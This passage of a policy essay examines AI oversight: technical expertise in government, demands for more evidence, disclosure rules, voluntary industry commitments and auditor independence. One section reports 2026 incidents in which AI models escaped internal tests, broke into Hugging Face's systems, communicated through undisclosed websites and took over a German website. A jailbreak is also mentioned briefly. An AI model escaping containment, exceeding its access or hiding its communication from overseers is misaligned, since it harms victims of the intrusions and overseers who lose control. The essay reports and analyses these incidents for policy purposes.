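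None of these complaints was about a lack of expertise. Congress had a technical staff and gave it up, so the closure doesn't fit the start of the circle. Later events fit somewhat better. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, did not begin technology assessments until seven years after the closure. By then Congress had lost much of the capacity that the critics had expected other bodies to supply. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment to Keep up with Science* points out that both the audit office and the research service later had smaller workforces than when the technology office existed.

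A later review recommended strengthening those two bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) reports that the reviewers did not evaluate reviving the technology office because Congress had been building up the audit office's capacity since 2002. The House included $6 million to begin restoring the technology office in 2020, but the final bill contained nothing for it and gave the audit office $40 million more. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* reports that Peter Blair, a former assistant director of the technology office, told a hearing that the audit office had been slow to build the capacity. The law that created the technology office remains in force, so Congress could restart the office by funding it.

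The technology office advised Congress and had no authority over companies, so it was never an overseer. Its closure mattered for oversight because a legislature with fewer technical staff has to rely more on outsiders, including the companies it may want to regulate. That doesn't show that anyone closed the office to make Congress more dependent on outsiders.

### What companies tell regulators about AI

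Insiders can share what they know whenever a federal agency asks for public comments on AI policy. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 40 of these consultations across ten agencies. They excluded very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, then used AI models to help extract and classify every source cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

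Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. In the researchers' statistical model, a business comment of typical length contains about four citations and a university comment of the same length nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which cited websites most often.

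These figures are a poor measure of expertise. A company that has trained a frontier model may know things that no published paper contains, and its engineers can describe them without citing anyone. A commenter with little understanding can also cite many sources. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used each citation. They also did not know what the cited websites contained, and some of those sites may have held detailed technical reports. Companies may also leave the citing of sources to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses.

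The study therefore can't show that companies know less than universities, only that the companies' comments gave officials fewer sources to check. If the companies' advantage lies in unpublished knowledge, an overseer will need either their cooperation or the legal power to obtain that knowledge, and won't get either by waiting.

### Where the claim is right

Governments do have trouble acquiring technical knowledge. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) mentions fixed pay scales and slow hiring, which can put off specialists with better offers elsewhere. It adds that government agencies tend to adopt new technology late, although overseeing frontier AI will probably require using it. A regulator that knows much less than the companies also finds it hard not to defer to them, which can lead to regulatory capture.

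Ball's best practical example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on advanced AI chips. The controls have often had bipartisan support, yet Congress has underfunded the bureau, and its staff work with outdated computer systems. Ball concludes that Congress might also underfund a well-designed AI regulator.

Ball proposes instead that government license and supervise several private bodies, which would compete to certify frontier developers. A developer that opted in and met the standard would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by users who misused its models. The private bodies would not be tied to public pay scales, and Ball expects philanthropists to be willing to fund them.

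Private overseers could bring in expertise faster than a new agency would. But a developer could stay out of the scheme or choose the overseer it expected to be most lenient, which would leave overseers less protected from dismissal. Ball proposes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. Officials would have to apply them, so the government would still need experts who could tell a thorough private overseer from a lax one, though probably fewer than if it tested every model itself.

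Ball is predicting what Congress will do about funding, and he suggests another source of money. The same point is weaker coming from a legislator, who can vote on the budget. A legislator who says an agency lacks experts and then votes against paying for them is helping to cause the shortage.

Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, makes a broader objection, taken from the economist Harold Demsetz, that people often point to the faults of private companies and assume government would do better, without comparing the two. Zhang argues that government may lack technical expertise and respond too slowly, while competition sometimes pushes companies to make their products safer. He is right that supporters of oversight have to make the comparison. But he finds self-regulation most effective where users can see the improvement, and users can rarely see how thoroughly a company tested whether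 a model could help someone make a weapon.

Britain offers some evidence for the comparison. Its government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Ball accepts that, by most accounts, the institute and its American counterpart had recruited able experts despite the obstacles, so he leaves hiring off his list of problems unique to government. In late 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, for abilities in biology, hacking and software development before each model was released.

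So public bodies can hire people able to check a frontier model, which contradicts the premise that only insiders have the necessary knowledge. But the institutes could work on models before release only because the companies voluntarily gave them access. If a company had refused, the British institute could not have compelled it and would have had to wait for the public version. Its staff would have been just as skilled but would have known less about the model, and critics would have had more reason to call them ill-informed.

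## The demand for more evidence before acting

Someone can accept that public testers are as skilled as a company's own staff and still oppose giving them legal powers, arguing that nobody inside or outside the companies yet knows enough about the dangers to justify a law.

Several people objected to California's SB 1047 in 2024 on the grounds that more evidence was needed. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat in Congress, and other representatives wrote to Governor Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed the bill. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both, along with Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Casado wanted lawmakers to keep the existing rules until they understood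 AI's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

Asking for evidence is normal. Tran and colleagues point out that a 2021 Biden administration memorandum committed federal agencies to making decisions guided by the best available science. The request becomes a problem when nobody says how much evidence would be enough.

### How the demand delays a law

If legislators want the kind of proof that scientists expect before announcing a discovery, they can't get it for a danger that has never occurred. Even a long record without accidents may be weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. If every flight had carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, there would still have been a 39 percent chance of nine safe flights in a row.

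The company often holds the evidence that would settle the matter. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that occasionally threatened users. Microsoft fixed the faults but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the technical and organisational choices that led to them. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote a lawyers' guide which warns that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may count against the company in a later lawsuit. A company whose staff have learned not to record dangers can therefore truthfully tell a legislature that it has no record of them.

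Research can also prolong the wait without anyone acting dishonestly. Good researchers end a study by listing what they still don't know, and an opponent of a law can cite that list as a reason to wait for the next study. If each study takes two years and has a 30 percent chance of satisfying the legislature, the expected wait is 2/0.3, or about 6.7 years. If opponents raise the standard so that each study has a 10 percent chance, the expected wait becomes 20 years.

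### How much evidence is enough

A legislature can choose sensibly without proof. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a harm H, and let p be the chance that the harm would otherwise occur. Adopting the measure costs C for certain and saves pH on average, so it is worth adopting when

p > C/H.

If C is $100 million and H is $10 billion, the threshold is 1 percent. A study that raised the best estimate of p from 0.5 percent to 3 percent would justify the measure, even though the harm would still be unproven and unlikely.

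The rule assumes that the measure works perfectly and does no damage of its own. Let e be the share of the harm that the measure would prevent, and U the cost of its unintended effects. The condition becomes

p > (C + U)/(eH).

If the measure prevents only half the harm and delays useful products at a cost of $200 million, the threshold rises from 1 percent to 6 percent. Option value raises it further if the legislature is likely to learn something important soon. U could be so large that no value of p would justify the measure, for instance if a rule shifted the market to much less careful companies abroad. So supporters still have to show that the measure would work and what it would cost, though those questions are often easier to study than the chance of a catastrophe.

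### Tobacco

Tobacco is the best-documented case of an industry demanding more evidence in bad faith, because lawsuits later brought out the companies' internal papers.

In January 1954 American cigarette makers published a newspaper advertisement, the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which denied there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised money for research. Ten years later the US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, concluded that smoking did cause lung cancer in men. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who nevertheless told Congress in 1965 not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". The cigarette company Brown & Williamson described doubt as "our product" in an internal paper from 1969.

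S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, helped to organise its campaign to delay action on smoking. He later broke with the company and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, but Green knew how his former company had used the demand.

In August 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge, ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the major cigarette companies had known for decades that smoking caused disease and had denied it to the public. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. That June, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products. The demand for proof was only one reason for the delay. The industry also had lobbyists and the support of legislators from tobacco-growing states.

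Casper and colleagues print passages from the tobacco, climate and AI debates with the subject removed, and invite readers to guess which debate each came from. The passages do sound alike, but someone who is hiding evidence can use the same words as someone who has none. By 1965 researchers had gathered a great deal of evidence on smoking and cancer, whereas in 2024 nobody had a comparable record of AI catastrophes. The comparison would be much stronger if documents showed an AI company publicly denying a danger that it accepted in private.

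### Passing laws to get the evidence

Besides citing the tobacco precedent, Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence on AI is biased, so a legislature that acts only on what researchers have shown will neglect some problems. Researchers tend to study what they can measure. They can easily test whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group of people, for example, but subtler prejudice is harder to detect and can remain after a developer has trained the open hostility away.

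The people doing the research may add to the bias. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Most academic computer scientists in a sample that Casper and colleagues cite had worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. Industry's involvement affects which questions researchers ask, though it doesn't make any particular finding wrong.

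Casper and colleagues then separate *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule would help to reduce that ignorance.

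They propose 15 goals of this kind. Nine would require developers to register their most capable models or to document something about them:

- the model's registration with a government body
- its intended uses and basic facts such as its size
- the developer's own risk assessments
- risk assessments by an independent third party
- plans for reducing risks to society
- monitoring after release
- security measures
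- the computing power used
- any procedures for shutting the model down

The other six are a government AI institute, publication of the documents with sensitive parts removed, labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection, incident reporting, and a power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.

These duties are light. The goal on shutdown, for example, would only require developers to record whether they have a shutdown procedure, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut down their models. According to a February 2025 count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals and the United States only one, the goal of having an AI institute. The state laws described earlier have since added several others, including registration in New York and audits in Illinois.

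Their estimate of the burden is less convincing than their estimate of the benefit. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" without measuring it, although they point out that the largest developers had already promised to do some of the more demanding work. They also answer the objection that the documents could lead to stricter laws later, replying that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what people who want evidence-based policy are asking for.

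### The case for a high standard

In September 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, one of the articles Casper and colleagues criticise. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They feared that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. As an example of a weak foundation, they cited the use of computing power to decide which models a law covers, because they saw no solid evidence for the thresholds governments had chosen.

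In the meantime, they wanted early-warning systems, more openness from developers and research into marginal risk. They wrote that transparency requirements would help people analyse the risks. They also proposed a blueprint matching possible events, such as a model gaining a specific ability, with policy responses. People who disagree about whether an event will happen could still agree on what to do if it does.

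Casper and colleagues find the article's milestones too vague, and point out that a taxonomy of AI risks, the first milestone, already existed. They also charge that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed for-profit affiliations, including a Meta vice-president and several founders of AI companies. Bommasani and colleagues later added a note saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. Readers had a right to know about these affiliations, which are a reason to check the argument carefully but don't refute it. The transparency requirements that the article supported could have imposed duties on some of the same companies.

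A deeper objection, made by Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is that nobody has a sound way to estimate p, the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents among similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of small impacts, but there are no similar past cases or comparable theory for extinction by AI. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median specialist in forecasting put it at 0.38 percent.

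A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never reports less than 1 percent. Under one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better.

They are especially worried about cost-benefit calculations like the one above. If H is vast enough, C/H becomes so small that a guess can justify almost any restriction. They add that governments should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want the restriction.

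One reader replied that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions too. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident in this claim. Their principle about freedom may still support a presumption against restrictions, but it is a moral claim that more evidence can't settle.

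The disagreement matters much more for some measures than for others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the harm would amount to $100 trillion. A halt to frontier development that cost $1 trillion and eliminated the risk would be worthwhile if the probability of harm were above 1 percent. The median AI expert's estimate would justify the halt, but the median forecaster's would not. A reporting rule that cost $100 million and removed only a thousandth of the risk would be worthwhile above 0.1 percent, which both estimates exceed.

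A legislature can also use the rule without a precise value of p. It can work out the threshold first and then ask whether the risk is plausibly above it. Similarly, in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI and recommends ways of handling uncertainty that don't depend on a single probability.

### Whether mandatory disclosure would satisfy both sides

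A duty to disclose comes close to satisfying everyone in this dispute. Casper and colleagues call for one, and Bommasani and colleagues favour transparency requirements but want more research into what companies should report and to whom. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the extreme risk is negligible, which a duty to disclose seems to do because it can also reveal ordinary problems such as fraud and poor security.

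But companies can disclose only what they have looked for, so a reporting duty works better alongside independent testing. Reporting also cannot provide past cases of an unprecedented event, so some of the disagreement about extinction will remain under any reporting law.

Disclosure also leaves open what should happen when the evidence arrives. Opponents can ask for more again unless a legislature has already turned a blueprint like Bommasani and colleagues' into if-then rules.

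### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. These incidents are some of the most important evidence so far. California's disclosure law was meant to bring out evidence, but none of the incidents triggered it, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI made its models' role public without a legal duty to do so.

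More incidents became public in September. OpenAI's agents had used over ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The agents had also taken over a German website in the spring, and company officials kept quiet about it for weeks after finding out. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its own.

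The incidents showed that models could get out of a test and break into another company's systems, but not that a model would cause mass deaths. Someone who had asked for evidence of that in 2024 could therefore remain unconvinced without being inconsistent.

OpenAI's position changed the most, although the change began before July. Axios (2025) reported in March 2025 that the leading AI companies had moved from asking for regulation to promoting policies for growth and competition with China. That August, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. According to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), by June 2026 OpenAI was proposing mandatory federal tests of the most capable models but did not want regulators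 to decide whether a company could release those models.

After the incident, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Then, on 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that "the greater risk now is waiting too long", which is close to the opposite of the demand for more evidence. He asked Congress for common tests, independent assessments and incident reporting, all of which would produce evidence.

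He also endorsed four California bills, and attributed the company's change of position on some of them to a recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI had earlier lobbied against some of the four, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The same report mentions critics close to the White House who think the companies want rules that would raise costs for smaller competitors. Lehane proposed limiting the federal rules to the few companies at the frontier, which partly answers that criticism. The same day, Newsom signed two of the bills, on independent assessment and AI auditors.

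The details of a reporting rule affect how much evidence it yields. Constantin reports that in August OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording might have excluded the German website case if the agents took nothing confidential. Lehane's September version also covered altering or destroying protected systems. It required written notice to the affected organisation. That notice would not necessarily reach the public, though he also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents.

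In August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but did not back a bill that would let the government shut down a runaway model, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. In September he said that existing laws on cyberattacks were probably enough if officials enforced and adapted them. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face's CEO Says We Doesn't Need* (2026) used his view to argue against a new AI bureaucracy. His doubts about new regulation are hard to dismiss as self-protection, because his company was the victim of such an attack. But enforcing existing law also depends on finding out whose model carried out an attack, and the public reporting he asked for in August would help with that.

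The White House did not change its position. President Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, agreed with him that people were too worried, according to The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’: Trump dismisses AI danger warnings as a hoax* (2026). David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of science and technology advisers, described the reaction as "becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He said new regulation was unnecessary because developers should make their products safe and would be liable if something went wrong. He also told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own if their unreleased models were dangerous enough, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. Under this approach, the companies that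 hold the evidence of danger also decide whether to slow down.

These opponents no longer relied mainly on a lack of evidence, and instead cited competition with China, existing liability and the companies' motives. The people who had asked for evidence in 2024 were mostly different, so this change doesn't show that anyone invented a new objection after losing an old one. But none of the opponents in these reports named a finding that would change their mind.

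ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) quotes Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, as saying that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Many people thought the summer's incidents were such a moment. They had not led to a federal statute by early December, but five months is a short time for federal legislation, especially with an election during that time.

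## Voluntary commitments offered in place of law

In response to the summer's incidents, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models and bring in outside auditors, but no authority can enforce the accord.

A voluntary commitment can slow down a law. When companies promise to do part of what a bill would require, legislators have less reason to spend scarce time on the bill, especially if they can point to the promise when voters ask what they have done. Later, when fewer people are watching, the companies can change the promise without anyone's permission. This can happen without anyone planning it, since a company may make a promise sincerely and find a few years later that keeping it costs more than expected.

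### What a promise is worth

The earlier formula for the value of staying free of oversight, W = V / (r + h), can also show who gains from a promise. Suppose keeping the promise costs the company c a year and lowers the yearly chance of a binding law from h to h′. The value of staying free becomes

(V − c) / (r + h′).

Suppose a company gains V = $1 billion a year from operating without a law, the discount rate r is 0.10, and the yearly chance h of a law passing is 0.40. The company's freedom is then worth V/(r + h), or $2.00 billion. If a promise costs c = $100 million a year and lowers the chance of a law to h′ = 0.30, that value rises to $2.25 billion, net of the promise's cost. The company gains from the promise whenever c/V is below (h − h′)/(r + h), which here is 20 percent.

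The public can also gain. If q is the share of the law's protection that the promise provides, then at the same discount rate the public is better off when q is above (h − h′)/(r + h), which is again 20 percent. A promise that provided 30 percent of the protection would leave both sides better off, while one that provided 5 percent would help only the company. But the company can reduce q after the bill fails. If the promise has no effect on the chance of a law, the public gains from any protection it provides.

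It matters whether a voluntary promise displaced a law or only came before it. The order of events proves little, because companies can write a promise faster than legislators can pass a law. The evidence would be better if a specific bill with a realistic chance of passing lost support after the promise, and its former supporters gave the promise as their reason. It would be stronger still if a similar legislature that received no promise passed the same bill. Internal company papers could show that executives meant to prevent a law, but not that they succeeded.

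### The SEC's voluntary supervision of investment banks

In the early 2000s the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the brokerage businesses of the big Wall Street investment banks but had no legal authority over their parent companies. No law required the parent companies to calculate capital or maintain liquidity for the whole group, as the SEC explained in 2008. In 2004 the SEC created a voluntary scheme, the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, and the five largest investment banks joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

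The banks agreed to meet capital and liquidity standards for the whole group and to let the SEC examine it. In return, their brokerages could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. European regulators would also accept the SEC as the group's supervisor, which spared the banks a separate European regime.

Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 and was sold to JPMorgan Chase. That September the SEC's inspector general released two reports on the programme. The SEC had repeatedly missed warning signs at Bear Stearns, according to the summary in CBS News' *Will There be an SEC Next Year?*. The inspector general also found that Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements, so meeting them was not enough to keep a bank from failing.

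The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme the same month. By then Lehman had gone bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and the other two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Cox said in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work". He said the programme had a weaker mandate and was less effective because the banks could withdraw whenever they liked. He attributed the inspector general's main findings to the SEC's lack of legal authority.

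Cox had a reason to blame the law rather than his own agency. Bear Stearns would also have met the same capital standards under a compulsory programme, and examiners can miss warning signs under any statute. But his point about withdrawal is still sound, because an examiner who pushes a bank hard has less influence if the bank can leave the programme.

The programme is weak evidence that promises displace American laws, because Congress was not close to passing a law on group supervision in 2004 and the binding rules the banks avoided were European.

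### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights, let outsiders report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their models can and can't do, research social risks, and build AI that helps with major problems such as disease.

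*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed scoring scheme based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

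A zero here means the company disclosed nothing that earned a point. It may have protected its weights well and kept the details secret, which can be sensible security. But the public then can't tell whether it kept its promise, while an overseer with a legal right to information could check in private.

The commitments did not stop the government from acting. Three months after the first companies signed, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law, but no such bill was close to passing, so the commitments did not displace one. The order's binding requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

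### Anthropic's pause pledge

Companies also make promises on their own. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

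Anthropic's stated reason was that, given how fast AI was advancing, it did not feel it made sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). A company that stops alone may hardly reduce the danger, and it loses customers, investors and influence. Thomas adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by cutting the time it spent on safety tests before release.

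His conclusion that competition left Anthropic no choice is too strong, since the company could have kept the pledge and accepted the losses. It also had competitors when it made the pledge, and a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. But Anthropic's reason is a good argument for binding law, because a rule that applied to every frontier developer would not put a careful one at a disadvantage.

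The change shows how little the public can rely on a company's promise once circumstances shift, even when the company gives its reasons openly. It does not show that the pledge delayed a law while it was in place. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it could not have preserved the pledge because it lets developers rewrite their own safety frameworks.

### Voluntary testing by the federal government

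The Trump administration returned to the subject of Biden's revoked order in 2026, when the president planned to sign an executive order on 21 May setting up federal reviews of new models before release. He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said he worried that the order could "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Gizmodo reported that more than 60 conservative leaders, including Trump's longtime ally Steve Bannon, had urged him to sign.

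President Trump signed a revised executive order in private on 2 June. Participating companies submit certain advanced models to federal agencies 30 days before release. The draft had proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Accounts of the draft conflict on the more important question of whether its 90-day testing was mandatory. The Next Web says it was, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions "nearly identical", which would be an odd description if only one had made testing compulsory. The evidence is therefore stronger that the review was shortened than that testing was made voluntary. The shorter review weakened oversight even if testing was never mandatory, because testers have a third of the time to find a problem.

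O'Brien (2026) reports that Senator Warner welcomed the order but criticised the administration for having to redo something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year". The revived version still imposed no legal duty.

In practice, companies had strong reasons to cooperate. The June export controls on Anthropic's models came after Amazon reported a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Other companies could see that the same might happen to them. OpenAI negotiated with the government before widely releasing GPT-5.6, although the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes the process as a scramble in which agencies sometimes disagreed.

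A voluntary scheme backed by a threat like this can change what companies do. But officials can apply the threat unpredictably, and companies can't easily tell in advance what will satisfy them. The government and the companies had not agreed on a standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before officials should act. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a standard might have avoided the export controls, in which case the lack of clear rules hurt a company they would have regulated.

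Testers also need money. The federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the centre needed $84 million a year to carry out its part of Trump's AI plan.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump has told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives who signed the Accord with him: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several other executives attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

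The text takes up a single page. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, and on 3 December they met administration officials and set dates for them, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

| What each company agreed to have | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
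| An internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The passages reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) state that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops, and that the companies are committed to them either way.

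Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it gives outsiders none of the four powers that make oversight binding. The auditor reports its findings to a committee of the company's own board, the company decides what to do about them, nobody can fine the company for doing nothing, and the company can replace the auditor. Consumer protection law may punish a company that lies about keeping the Accord, but it doesn't stop a company from openly leaving.

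The terms are also vague. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the government appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't say who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have the firm that designed its controls assess them, or leave the biggest risks out of the assessment. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and could benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but anyone can check the Accord's text for these omissions.

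The companies may find it hard to fill these gaps together. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that meetings where competitors set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Unlike a voluntary commitment, a statute could permit the companies to cooperate on safety.

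Trump's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on policy. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including how to keep models under control and who should be accountable for them (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

The people involved disagree about whether the Accord replaces a law. Amodei, whose company had promised earlier that month to let outside evaluators work inside it, called the Accord only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the Accord as Washington's self-regulatory response to the safety failures. Opponents blocked an AI bill in the Senate on the day of the signing, but the timing alone doesn't show that the Accord was the reason.

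The FRONTIER Act would require outside audits, so it is the kind of bill the Accord might have displaced, but legislators do not seem to have lost interest. Lau and colleagues report that in November Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to add duties, including disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. By early December there was no good evidence that the Accord had displaced the bill, although that could change if members who had supported audits began citing the Accord as a reason to drop them.

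### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditing falls between a voluntary promise and full government oversight. Auditors can look inside the company, but in most schemes the company picks and pays them.

A company's freedom to choose its auditors can matter even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious fault. A company with such a fault that can try three auditors and publish only the best report has a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting a clean one. The chance is higher if auditors also know that they may lose next year's contract over a harsh report.

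The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors chosen and paid by the plants reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent did. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants cut their pollution. AI safety is much harder to measure than air pollution, so an AI auditor might find it easier to slant a report, and an honest one might find it harder to prove that it hadn't.

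California legislated on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 resembles Ball's scheme of competing private overseers, which the bill calls *independent verification organisations*. Under the bill as Thomas described it in April, a state commission would license these organisations. AB 1405 concerns the auditors' conduct. Its original version required them to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct.

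LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* lists SB 813 as having failed in this session, but press reports say Newsom signed it on 9 September. LawAI may be describing an earlier version, which offered protection from liability for harm.

Neither account removes LawAI's main objection, that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under California's proposal, the FRONTIER Act and a pilot scheme in Connecticut. The three differ in how much they require of developers. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier, which would report to federal overseers. In Connecticut, the state may approve up to five verifiers, and their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Thomas criticises SB 813 for being voluntary, a weakness it shares with Ball's scheme.

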